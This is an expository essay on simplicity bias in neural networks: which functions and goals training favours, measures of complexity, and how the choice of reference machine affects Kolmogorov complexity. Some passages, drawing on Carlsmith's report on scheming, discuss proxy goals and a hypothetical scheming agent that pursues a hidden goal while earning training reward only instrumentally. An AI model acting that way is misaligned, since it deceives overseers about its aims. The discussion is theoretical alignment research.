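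A more exact argument is based on the noise in SGD, which arises because each batch gives a slightly different slope. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), if this noise were constant over time, equally strong in every direction and of the right strength, SGD would follow the same equation as a method for sampling from a Bayesian posterior. But the noise in real networks is stronger in some directions than in others. The sampling method may also need an extremely long time to settle, while training in the experiment stopped as soon as the networks fitted the data.

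### Where the agreement breaks down

If volume explains the agreement, the agreement should weaken when the functions that fit the data have more similar volumes. The team tested this by randomising 20% of the training labels, which flattened the posterior. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks computed one of them. The other three-quarters or so computed functions that never appeared in the Gaussian process's sample. The trained networks' average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

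Details of training have smaller effects. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, test error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 images to 2.67% with batches of 512, but with squared-error loss it fell as batches grew. Step size may matter too. A theoretical model of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps missed functions that together accounted for about a third of the probability under SGD.

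The biggest limitation for predicting goals is the choice of test images. They came from the same collection as the training images, and the networks labelled about 98% of them correctly. An intended goal and a proxy goal agree on inputs of this kind. Testing whether training produces goals in the proportions suggested by P(f) would require counting how often networks follow each goal on inputs where the goals disagree, such as the robot's rooms with the colours swapped. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues could not measure P_SGD for functions with many test errors, because such functions never came up, and they only conjecture that it falls off in the same way as P_B.

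### Changing the prior but not the architecture

The two probabilities are correlated, but some other property of the networks could be responsible for what they learn. A better test is to change the prior and see whether the trained networks change with it. Tanh networks allow this test because the scale of their starting weights controls the strength of their simplicity bias.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this with the ten-layer tanh networks from the previous section. They compared a strongly biased version, whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, with a weakly biased one, whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 8. They chose a target function, trained each version on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts.

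On simple targets, the version with the stronger simplicity bias made far fewer test errors. Its advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both versions did badly. The strongly biased version most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased one usually learned a function more complex than the target. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

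The team could also predict the complexity of what the networks learned. Suppose a function gives the wrong label on a fraction ε of all inputs. If m training inputs are drawn independently, the chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − ε)^m. Averaged over training sets, its posterior is therefore roughly proportional to

P(f) × (1 − ε)^m.

A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 1 in 850. If it is also ten bits simpler than the target function, and the prior halves with every bit, it starts out 1,024 times as likely as the target. After 64 examples it is still slightly more likely than the target, but after 100 it is only about 1/37 as likely.

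Mingard, Rees and colleagues grouped functions by complexity, multiplied the measured prior for each group by an estimate of this survival probability, and compared this prediction with what SGD produced. The prediction captured the main trends across both versions of the network, several targets and several training set sizes. This is good evidence that the prior affects trained networks, at least small ones trained only until they fit the data.

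The bias can also be a disadvantage. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner can beat chance on unseen inputs, so a network that does well on simple targets must do slightly worse than chance on some others. In the preprint version of the same work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues give the example of parity, which has a short description but on which trained networks could do worse than guessing.

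The team also trained wider tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights again led to more test errors, and the difference narrowed when the team corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST labels. These networks were too large for the team to repeat the full prediction, so the evidence for images is that the results resemble those of the small experiment. Mingard, Rees and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds, beyond the simplicity bias at initialisation.

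### Forgetting the starting weights

Changing the scale of the starting weights changes the prior, but it also changes where training begins and how it proceeds. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 25 scales, from 0.1 to 2.5, to find out how much of the scale's effect lasts. They measured the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales. A large gap means the trained network still depends on its starting scale.

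| Training method (batches of 128) | Gap in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD with small steps | 26.5 points |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) | 4.7 points |
| Adam | 4.3 points |
| Muon, a newer optimiser | 4.0 points |
| Standard recipe: SGD with large steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images | 0.0 points |

With small steps, SGD fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from about 85% down to 59%. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. The standard recipe removed the gap and reached the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

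A network's starting weights can affect which solution training reaches, even in a very small example. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the right answer requires ab = 1, which many pairs of weights satisfy. When gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes, so the starting weights determine which pair training reaches. Weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, makes a² − b² shrink exponentially. The noise and finite step size of ordinary SGD also shrink it, but much more slowly.

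Das and colleagues turn this into three rough clocks for forgetting. Let η be the step size, b the batch size and λ the strength of weight decay, and add up over all training steps:

- SGD noise: (1/b) × Σ η²
- weight decay: λ × Σ η
- Adam and similar methods: Σ η

With small steps and batches of 128, the first clock reaches only about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, which fits the lack of any change. With batches of 16 and steps ten times as large, it reaches 4.7, and the gap falls from 22.8 points to 9.7. The gap is also smaller at higher values of the weight-decay clock, with 17.4 points remaining at 0.94 and less than one point at 4.7. The clocks come from simple linear models, and the team offers them as a way to organise the results, not as a theorem about real networks.

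They conclude that in practice the Occam's razor that matters comes from regularisation during training, meaning weight decay and other pressures that favour some solutions over others, and not from the bias at initialisation. If that is right, P(f) is a poor guide to which functions modern training tends to produce.

But the measurements do not quite support this. The study measured accuracy, not the complexity of the functions the networks learned. Its networks also used batch normalisation, which cancels most of the effect of weight scale on the function. P(f) may therefore have been nearly the same at every scale, and if so, the standard recipe's uniform results do not show that training erased its effect. The gap under slow SGD could instead come from the training process, since a step of a given size changes large weights proportionally less.

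The study weakens the previous experiment's evidence from images. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained those networks with plain SGD and a step size of 0.001, the step size at which Das and colleagues found the strongest memory. The effect of the starting scale might therefore disappear under the standard recipe. Neither team tested language models or agents.

### When a complex rule becomes cheaper

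A network could also prefer simple functions without remembering anything about its starting weights. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels, and then encodes each label using the rule's predictions. If the rule gives the correct label a probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. The total cost is

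L(rule) + Σ −log₂ p(correct label),

where L(rule) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. An ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to describe and a complex rule takes 50. They predict most examples equally well, so those examples add the same number of bits to both totals and we can leave them out. On a distinguishing example, the complex rule gives the correct label a probability of nearly 1, while the simple rule gives it 1/4, which adds 2 bits to the simple rule's total.

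| Distinguishing examples | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 bits | 50 bits |
| 10 | 30 bits | 50 bits |
| 20 | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| 30 | 70 bits | 50 bits |

The complex rule takes 40 more bits to describe but saves 2 bits on each distinguishing example, so the two totals are equal at 40 / 2 = 20 distinguishing examples, and the complex rule has the shorter total after that. If only one training example in a hundred is distinguishing, the learner needs about 2,000 examples to reach that point. If the simple rule gave the correct label a probability of only 0.01, each mistake would add about 6.6 bits to its total, and seven distinguishing examples would be enough to favor the complex rule.

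The learner never gives up the simple rule if no training example distinguishes it from the alternatives, no matter how many rooms the robot sees with the green door on the left.

This is Bayes' rule expressed in bits. A description of L bits corresponds to a prior of 2^(−L), so 40 extra bits make the complex rule about a trillion times less likely than the simple one at first. Each distinguishing example then multiplies the complex rule's odds by four, so 20 examples make the two rules equally likely, since 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰.

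Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch rules at the predicted point. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. With an ideal colour rule, each label still takes about 0.81 bits to encode, so the networks should use colour only when there is little data. They did rely on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large.

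In a second experiment, more data made the networks less robust. The team randomly flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict the label only 85% of the time. Colour tracked all the labels, including the flipped ones, but which colour went with which label reversed between two equally common groups of images. A watermark identified each image's group, but using it required memorising 100 patterns. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data they switched to combining the watermark with colour, which predicted the training labels better but would fail if the watermarks changed. So adding training data can move a network away from the rule its designers wanted if a more complex proxy predicts the training labels better.

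The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across different noise levels and numbers of watermarks. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory assumes that each rule uses separate features and predicts a sudden switch.

The result depends on how the team measured L(rule). They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra prediction loss before the networks had learned it. On this measure, a rule is simple if the same kind of network can learn it from few examples. This makes the result less surprising than it would be if L were program length, but the prediction could still have failed, because how fast a network learns two features separately need not determine which one it uses when both are available. L therefore also depends on what the network has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest that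 pretraining can lower L for a complex rule by supplying part of the rule in advance.

These networks were trained with AdamW, one of the methods that largely removed the effect of the starting scale in the CIFAR-10 study, but they still favored the feature that was easier to learn when data were scarce. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different architectures and data, but it fits the idea that a simplicity bias can survive even when training removes the effect of the starting scale. The relevant kind of simplicity may then be ease of learning, or small weights, rather than high P(f).

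### Does simplicity explain good generalisation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues think there is a gap in a common argument for the simplicity bias. The argument is that neural networks must prefer simple functions, because they do well on new examples even though they can fit almost any data.

Classical learning theory has a theorem that resembles Occam's razor, but it concerns sets of functions rather than individual ones. If a learner chooses from a set with limited capacity, meaning limited ability to fit arbitrary labels, its error on the training data is probably close to its error on new data. This holds even for a small set of very complicated functions. The set of all sine curves sin(αx), however, has unlimited capacity even though α is its only adjustable number.

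The classical theorem does not help with large networks because the set of functions they can reach in training is far too large. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that such networks can fit images with random labels. Newer explanations, including that of Mingard, Rees and colleagues, therefore rely on the simplicity of the individual function the network learns. The theorem does not cover this kind of simplicity, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no other theorem that does. Some bounds come close, but they are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen in advance.

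The experiments with tanh networks are consistent with this. A strong simplicity bias helped on simple targets and hardly helped on very complex ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues attribute the success of networks to the bias combined with structured data, which leaves open why real data should have the right structure.

For predicting goals, the gap matters less than it may seem, because whether training favours simple functions is a separate question from whether simple functions generalise well. A proxy goal is a case where a simple function generalises badly. But the gap does mean that good performance on new examples does not by itself show that a network has a simplicity bias, since another bias that suited the data would have the same effect. The evidence has to come from experiments that measure or change the bias directly.

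One possible answer that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss is that datasets contain simple patterns partly because of how people collect and organise them. The same process can also introduce unintended ones, such as a green door always being on the left.

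## Which simplicity: program length, circuit size, parameter count or weight norm

The measures of complexity in these experiments mostly agree on small Boolean problems. But two measures can also rank the same pair of goals in opposite orders. Anyone who predicts that training favours simple goals therefore needs a reason to think that training keeps one particular measure low.

### Five measures

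Take a function f that has n binary inputs and outputs 0 or 1.

- Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), is the length in bits of its shortest program on a given reference machine, however long that program takes to run.
- Its circuit size is the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that computes f. Signals pass through a circuit once, so a calculation with many steps usually needs many gates.
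- Its parameter count is the smallest number of non-zero weights with which a given kind of network can compute f.
- Its weight norm is the smallest total size of the weights in a network that computes f. The usual total is the sum of squared weights (strictly, the norm is the square root of this), which weight decay pushes down.
- Its average sensitivity is the number of inputs that would change the output if flipped one at a time, averaged over all 2ⁿ input combinations.

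A function with a small circuit always has a fairly short program. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, counts at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, since each gate is one of three types and takes signals from at most two others. Specifying one of these circuits takes at most T log₂(3T²) bits, or about 1,500 bits for 100 gates. But a function with a short program may need a huge circuit, because a short program can run for a very long time.

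Sensitivity is related to frequency. Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities (odd-or-even checks) over different groups of inputs, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones, and parities over large groups correspond to high frequencies. If outputs are written as −1 and 1, the squared weights add up to 1, and the average sensitivity is the average group size, weighted by those squares. A function with average sensitivity 1 therefore has at least 90% of its squared weight on groups of ten inputs or fewer. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) uses this connection but criticises the measure, because it is hard to extend to real-valued outputs and does not match how language models behave. For example, the first and last words of a text consistently influence these models most.

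### Short to rewrite, small in weights, or merely likely

In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of his report on scheming, Carlsmith complains that people discussing this topic are often vague about which kind of simplicity they mean. He distinguishes three senses.

Re-writing simplicity is the length of the code needed, in a language such as Python, to write out the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Hubinger uses this sense, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity. It assumes that the network implements something more abstract than its own list of multiplications, since otherwise the code would just reproduce the network.

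Parameter simplicity concerns how many weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers this sense because gradient descent has to work with weights. He also argues that training might favour algorithms that use fewer weights because they leave more available for earning reward in other ways. This argument is strongest when weights are scarce, since a network with many spare weights gains little from freeing a few more.

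Trivial simplicity, the sense behind his objection to the simplicity-bias bound, just means high probability. Suppose a thousand people in a town are equally likely to have committed a murder. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about a half, so it takes about one bit of evidence to establish, while "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes several. The first hypothesis is simpler in this sense only because it is more likely.

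Carlsmith mentions a related confusion between a set and its members. Training may easily land in a large set of goals, but this does not make any particular goal in the set simple.

### Parity, the digits of pi and a lookup table

Four functions illustrate how widely the measures can differ. Each takes a whole number from 0 to 1,048,575, written as 20 binary digits. "Last digit" returns the last digit. "Parity" returns 1 if an odd number of the digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. "Digits of π" returns the binary digit of π at the position the input gives. "Lookup table" returns an answer chosen in advance by a separate coin flip for each of the 1,048,576 inputs.

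The function for π has to cover many digit positions to be a fair test. The millionth digit takes a lot of computation to work out, but a circuit that only has to output that digit can store it.

| Measure | Last digit | Parity | Digits of π | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | one short line (1st) | one line (2nd) | several lines (3rd) | about 1,050,000 bits (4th) |
| Smallest circuit | no gates (1st) | at most 76 gates (2nd) | no small circuit known (3rd or 4th) | at least 33,000 gates (3rd or 4th) |
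| Non-zero first-layer weights, two-layer network | 1 (1st) | 10,485,760 (4th) | fewer than parity (2nd or 3rd) | fewer than parity (2nd or 3rd) |
| Average sensitivity | 1 (1st) | 20 (4th) | about 10 (2nd or 3rd) | about 10 (2nd or 3rd) |

Four gates can check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 19 such checks in a row give the parity of 20 inputs, for a total of 76 gates. The figure of 33,000 comes from Jacot's count, because there are too few smaller circuits to compute more than a tiny share of the possible truth tables. The sensitivity given for the digits of π depends on the digits behaving like coin flips, as they appear to.

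The digits of π and the lookup table score about the same on every measure except program length, where they differ by about a million bits. An image classifier that makes one pass through its layers for each input can't use the short program for π, because the program takes more steps than one pass allows. Jacot says the smallest circuit is a poor substitute for the shortest program mainly when the program's running time is much greater than its length.

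Transformers appear to follow sensitivity more closely than program length. They struggle with parity over all the inputs, but *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) notes that they learn parity over a small fixed number of inputs well. The program for the smaller parity is hardly any shorter, but the function is less sensitive. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) gives the average sensitivity of parity over k inputs as k, regardless of how many other inputs the function ignores.

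Low sensitivity does not fully predict what transformers learn. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on long enough inputs, a transformer always has some input where changing any one symbol leaves the output the same. Transformers therefore can't compute the function FIRST, which returns the first symbol, on inputs that long, because changing that symbol always changes the output. The theory predicts that FIRST is effectively unlearnable, but transformers learn it at practical input lengths.

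### Two-layer networks and logical formulas

The two-layer networks in the table can be read as logical formulas. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) matches them to formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are lists of conditions joined by OR, such as "input 1 is on and input 2 is off, or input 3 is on".

Every first-layer weight in these networks is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit checks one condition. For "input 1 is on and input 2 is off", the unit computes x₁ − x₂ and sets negative results to 0. This gives 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 0 otherwise. The second layer outputs 1 if any hidden unit does, and a final switch can reverse this output.

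Each non-zero first-layer weight therefore corresponds to one mention of an input in the formula. Each of these weights has a square of 1, so the sum of their squares equals the number of non-zero weights. Mingard (2025) shows in his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, that the smallest possible sum for a function f is the length of its shortest DNF formula, K_DNF(f).

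The parity of two inputs is "input 1 on and input 2 off, or input 1 off and input 2 on", which has length 4. Parity over k inputs has length k × 2^(k−1). That is 448 for seven inputs and 10,485,760 for 20, as shown in the table, and no function of 20 inputs needs a longer formula. A deeper network could compute parity with far fewer weights by combining the inputs two at a time. The weight norm of a function therefore depends on the architecture as well as the function.

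In these networks, weight decay penalises long formulas. It multiplies the posterior probability of f by roughly e^(−λK_DNF(f)), where λ is the strength of the decay, assuming that the smallest-norm way of computing f dominates and that most of the norm is in the first layer. With λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.73 for parity over four inputs (length 32) and 0.011 for parity over seven (length 448), so weight decay makes seven-input parity another 64 times less likely relative to four-input parity.

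Mingard tested this on networks with seven inputs. With weight decay, the networks learned four-input parity perfectly, and their weights encoded its shortest formula, which has eight conditions. Weight decay did not help with parity over more inputs. This is good evidence that weight norm is the right measure for these networks, but Mingard trained them with a random search that accepts or rejects small changes to the weights, rather than with ordinary gradient descent. A greedy search designed to resemble gradient descent gave similar learning curves.

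Weight norm does not completely determine P(f), even here. In 10⁸ random draws with four inputs, all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions appeared. Parities appeared less often than functions that have equally long formulas but output 1 for only a few input combinations.

### Residual networks and circuits

Jacot studies a more realistic kind of network, the residual network (ResNet), in which each layer adds a correction to the signal it receives instead of replacing it. The weights and outputs can be any real number, so Jacot asks how many gates a circuit needs to approximate the network's function to within an error ε.

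Suppose the number of gates needed to compute a function to within error ε grows as ε^(−γ). A larger γ means a harder function, because halving the error multiplies the number of gates by 2^γ. The theory covers functions with γ above 2, for which halving the error takes more than four times as many gates. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for the tasks language models learn, based on how slowly the models' errors fall as the training data grows. With γ at 18, halving the error takes about 260,000 times as many gates.

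For these hard functions, a sum of many easily approximated functions is never much harder to approximate than all its parts combined. This property is called convexity (here it holds up to a constant factor), and downhill search works well on problems that have it. For the general problem of finding the smallest circuit, no known algorithm is much better than brute force.

The theorem relates circuit size to a weighted total of the network's weights, R(θ). A simplified version is

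R_lin(θ) = Σ |θᵢ| × (how strongly the output responds to a change in θᵢ).

A large weight that hardly affects the output adds little to this total.

The proof converts networks into circuits and circuits into networks. If R(θ) is small, one can delete all but roughly R(θ)²/ε² of the connections without changing the output by more than ε. With R(θ) = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, however many the network started with. In the other direction, a network can simulate a circuit by taking the smaller of two numbers for AND, the larger for OR, and changing the sign for NOT.

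These conversions are not exact. In the worst case, going from a circuit to a network and back squares the number of gates, so 1,000 gates could become a million. Minimising R(θ) could therefore rank a function that needs 1,000 gates behind one that needs 100,000. R(θ) also penalises sudden jumps in a function's output. Checking whether a number is greater than a half takes very few gates, but the output jumps from 0 to 1, and no ResNet with a limited R(θ) can reproduce that jump exactly.

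The theorem also does not show that ordinary training finds small circuits. R(θ) is not the sum of squares that weight decay reduces, and Jacot leaves for future work a proof that gradient descent reaches an approximately smallest circuit. *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* gives a similar but looser result, that the size of a network with any pattern of connections is polynomially related to the size of an equivalent set of logical rules.

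### Looped transformers and programs

A network that runs in a loop can reuse its weights to carry out a long calculation, which a circuit can't do with its gates. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly, gaining one position of memory each time, until they signal that they have finished. These transformers can run any program. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and has a maximum size.

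The theorem states that, as K(f) grows,

min Σ |θᵢ|^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the minimum is over all looped transformers that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. With p = 2, the left side is the sum of squared weights in units of δ².

One half of the proof turns a network into a program:

1. Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left side. If the total is N, the network has at most N non-zero weights.
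2. Units with no incoming non-zero weights do nothing, so one can remove them. The tables of weights that remain have at most N rows and N columns.
3. Recording the column of each non-zero weight takes about log₂ N bits. The rows and the sizes of the weights add only a few more bits each.
4. A program with this list and a fixed simulator for transformers can compute f, so K(f) is at most about N log₂ N.

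The other half stores a program in a network. Musat encodes the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large table of weights. A program of about a million bits (2²⁰) needs roughly 2²⁰/20, or 52,000, non-zero weights, because the position of each one encodes about 20 bits. A comparatively small set of extra weights reads the pattern, and another set of fixed size runs the program.

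A looped transformer can therefore compute the digits of π with a low weight norm, although no one knows a small circuit for them. Ordinary transformers do not loop internally, but Musat points out that letting them write intermediate text before answering has a similar effect. Program length may thus be more relevant to a language model that reasons in writing than to an image classifier.

The theorem has a serious weakness as a way to compare goals. The ratio approaches 1 for very complex functions, but this allows large differences between functions of similar complexity. If one goal takes a program of 1,000,000 bits and another takes 1,000,100, the goal with the longer program could have the smaller weight norm. For goals with very short programs, the machinery that runs the program adds a fixed amount to the weight norm, which could be larger than any difference between the goals.

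Musat shows that a network with the lowest possible sum of training loss and weight penalty would compress the data almost as well as the best choice under a prior proportional to 2^(−K(f)), if the penalty is matched to the complexity of the task. He also stresses that the result is only about this global optimum, not the path training takes, so it applies to a trained network only if training finds that optimum.

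The theorem also does not show that random weights favour short programs. Musat considers ever larger looped transformers with weights drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. He concludes that the usual priors over weights, such as the Gaussian, seem unlikely to match the 2^(−K(f)) prior, but he leaves open whether priors where the expected number grows without limit could still give a sensible distribution over programs. The simplicity bias that Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured in ordinary random networks is therefore not evidence for the effect of weight decay in looped ones, or vice versa.

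The weight norm of a trained network also may not be close to the minimum for its function. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this raises their sum of squares from 2 to 100.01. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs with 27 combinations of settings and found that networks with larger weight norms tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. If a small norm were a reliable sign of a simple function that generalises well, networks with larger norms should have tended to have a larger gap.

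Among the measures Zhang and colleagues compared, one based on the network's outputs had the strongest correlation with the gap. To compute this "effective degree", they moved in a straight line from one input to another, fitted a polynomial to the outputs along the way, and recorded how much of it consisted of high powers. Effective degree is closer to sensitivity than to program length.

### The smallest network that fits the data

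Hubinger argues that the smallest network that can fit the data is not a good model of what training finds. One might expect it to be if training favoured solutions with few weights. The argument uses a graph of language models trained to translate. As the models get larger, their training loss falls until they fit the data almost perfectly. Their loss on new examples is worst at about that size and then falls again in still larger models, a pattern known as double descent.

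Hubinger treats the number of parameters as a measure of speed, not simplicity. In a network without loops, each pass uses every weight, so a smaller network does less computation. He infers that real-world data come from rules with short descriptions rather than rules that are quick to compute. He therefore expects developers who want good generalisation to move away from small, fast networks. He also predicts that double descent would disappear if researchers could make functions available to a network in order of simplicity, because the first function that fitted the data would generalise best.

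The graph shows that the number of weights is a bad guide to how well a network generalises. A curve-fitting example makes this less surprising. Only one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through ten given points, even if it has to swing wildly between them. With a thousand coefficients, infinitely many polynomials fit, and a method with a suitable bias can find a smooth one. Similarly, the smallest network that fits the data can fit it in few ways, so any bias towards simple functions has little effect.

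But this is not evidence against parameter simplicity in Carlsmith's sense, which concerns how many of a network's weights an algorithm uses. A large network could generalise well because the function it learned uses few of its weights. The graph varies only the size of the network, so we can't tell from it whether networks prefer functions that use few weights, short programs or low sensitivity.

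### Two goals that change places

Suppose a robot sorts boxes, each with 20 lamps that can be on or off. In training, it sees 1,000 different patterns with an odd number of lit lamps and 1,000 with an even number. Its designers reward it for collecting the odd boxes and leaving the even ones. "Collect boxes with an odd number of lit lamps" fits the training data, and so does "collect boxes with one of these 1,000 patterns".

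| Measure | Odd number of lamps | The 1,000 patterns | Simpler goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | one line | about 10,500 bits | odd number |
| Smallest circuit | at most 76 gates | more than 500 gates | odd number |
| Non-zero first-layer weights, two-layer network | 10,485,760 | at most 20,000 | 1,000 patterns |
| Average sensitivity | 20 | 0.04 | 1,000 patterns |

The figures for program and circuit length hold for almost any list of 1,000 odd patterns, because there are too many such lists for most to have shorter descriptions. The second goal's sensitivity is so low because nearly every box differs from every listed box by at least two lamps.

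A robot with the first goal collects boxes with the 523,288 odd patterns it never saw in training, while a robot with the second ignores them. The claim that training favours the simpler goal supports either prediction, depending on the measure of simplicity.

Training might also produce neither goal, since a third rule that fits the same 2,000 boxes could be simpler than both under the relevant measure. The closest experiment gives little reason to expect training to produce the goal with the shortest program. A short program can compute parity, but Mingard's two-layer networks never did better than chance on parity over six or seven inputs, even after training on 96 of the 128 possible input combinations.

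## How the choice of reference machine changes which goal is simpler

Program length depends on the programming language, so a goal that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. A theorem limits how much the length of a goal's shortest program can differ between two languages, but the limit is often too loose to settle which of two particular goals is simpler. The theorem is therefore often not enough to support the usual response that the choice of language hardly matters.

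### The invariance theorem

A reference machine U is universal if it can simulate any other machine V when given a suitable interpreter. The interpreter is a fixed string v such that U, given v followed by any program p, produces the same output as V given p. The length of v in bits is |v|.

1. Let p be the shortest program that outputs x on V. Its length is K_V(x).
2. On U, v followed by p also outputs x, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|.
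3. If V is universal too, it can imitate U after reading some string u, and the same argument gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |u|.
4. The two complexities therefore differ by at most c, the larger of |u| and |v|.

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. If c is 1,000 bits and x has a complexity of a million bits on one machine, its complexity on the other differs by at most 0.1%. According to *Law without law* (2017), theorists use inequalities like these to justify picking a universal machine arbitrarily.

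To compare two goals, though, we need the difference between their complexities. Suppose goal g is D bits simpler than goal h on U. On V, g's advantage could be as small as D − (|u| + |v|), which may be negative. The theorem guarantees that the order is the same on both machines only if D is greater than the interpreters' combined length. A 125-character interpreter is 1,000 bits long. If both interpreters are that long, a goal that is 1,500 bits simpler on one machine could be more complex on the other.

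Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, note that the possible constants vary so widely that they play a major role in practice. Sterkenburg adds that if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the complexities per digit converge, but if we fix a sequence and then choose the machines, the difference can be arbitrarily large. The second case applies when someone compares two particular goals.

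### The hydrogen machine

Carlsmith uses "maximise hydrogen" as a stand-in for whatever long-term goal is simplest for an agent with a detailed world model. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, it might produce an agent that wants hydrogen, even if training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this prediction. But we can easily build a reference machine on which hydrogen is the simplest goal. Let U be an ordinary universal machine, and let H work as follows:

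- If the first bit is 0, H outputs "maximise hydrogen" and stops.
- If the first bit is 1, H runs U on the remaining bits.

H is universal because it can run any program for U after one extra bit. Hydrogen now takes one bit to specify, and every other goal takes one bit more than before. The lengths for U in this table are invented.

| Goal | Ordinary machine U | Hydrogen machine H |
|---|---|---|
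| Collect gold coins | 300 bits | 301 bits |
| Maximise hydrogen | 400 bits | 1 bit |
| Follow instructions honestly | 2,000 bits | 2,001 bits |

If the prior probability of a goal is proportional to 2^(−K), the gold-coin goal is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the hydrogen goal on U, while the hydrogen goal is 2³⁰⁰ times as probable as the gold-coin goal on H.

This is consistent with the invariance theorem. H can simulate U with a one-bit interpreter, but U needs an interpreter of at least 399 bits to simulate H, because that interpreter has to describe the hydrogen goal. The same construction works for any goal. For example, a machine that outputs "follow instructions honestly" when the first bit is 0 would make the intended goal the simplest.

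The design comes from Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. A random program outputs a particular string of a million coin flips with a probability of more than a half on his machine, compared with about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary one.

### Why the constant fades in prediction

In prediction, the effect of a bad choice of machine is temporary. Suppose the machine gives a false hypothesis a 300-bit advantage over the true one. If the false hypothesis needs one more bit than the true one to encode each new binary digit, the advantage is gone after 300 digits, just as distinguishing examples erased the simple rule's 40-bit advantage. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite the general result that, for any computable sequence without randomness, changing the machine changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

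However, the observed digits can favour one hypothesis over another only if the two predict them differently. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a sequence that starts with ten zeros. On a "natural" machine, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones, but on what he calls a "gruesome" machine it is longer. The next digit will rule out one of these hypotheses, but some other machine will favour a later switch to ones. Priors based on different machines almost surely agree in the end, but they are not guaranteed to agree after any given number of digits.

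Training may never produce an observation that distinguishes two goals. If an agent that wants gold coins and a scheming agent that wants hydrogen, and collects coins in training only as a means to get it, earn the same reward in every episode, the odds between them stay at their prior values however long training lasts. Those odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of coins on U and 2³⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of hydrogen on H. For a proxy such as the robot's left-hand door, the designers can at least add rooms with the colours swapped to distinguish it from the intended goal.

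Leike and Hutter describe a formal counterpart for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior over possible environments to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. They show that no general invariance theorem can hold for AIXI. For any computable policy, such as always going left, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. A mixture that assigns this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary universal prior a weight of ε/2 is still a universal prior.

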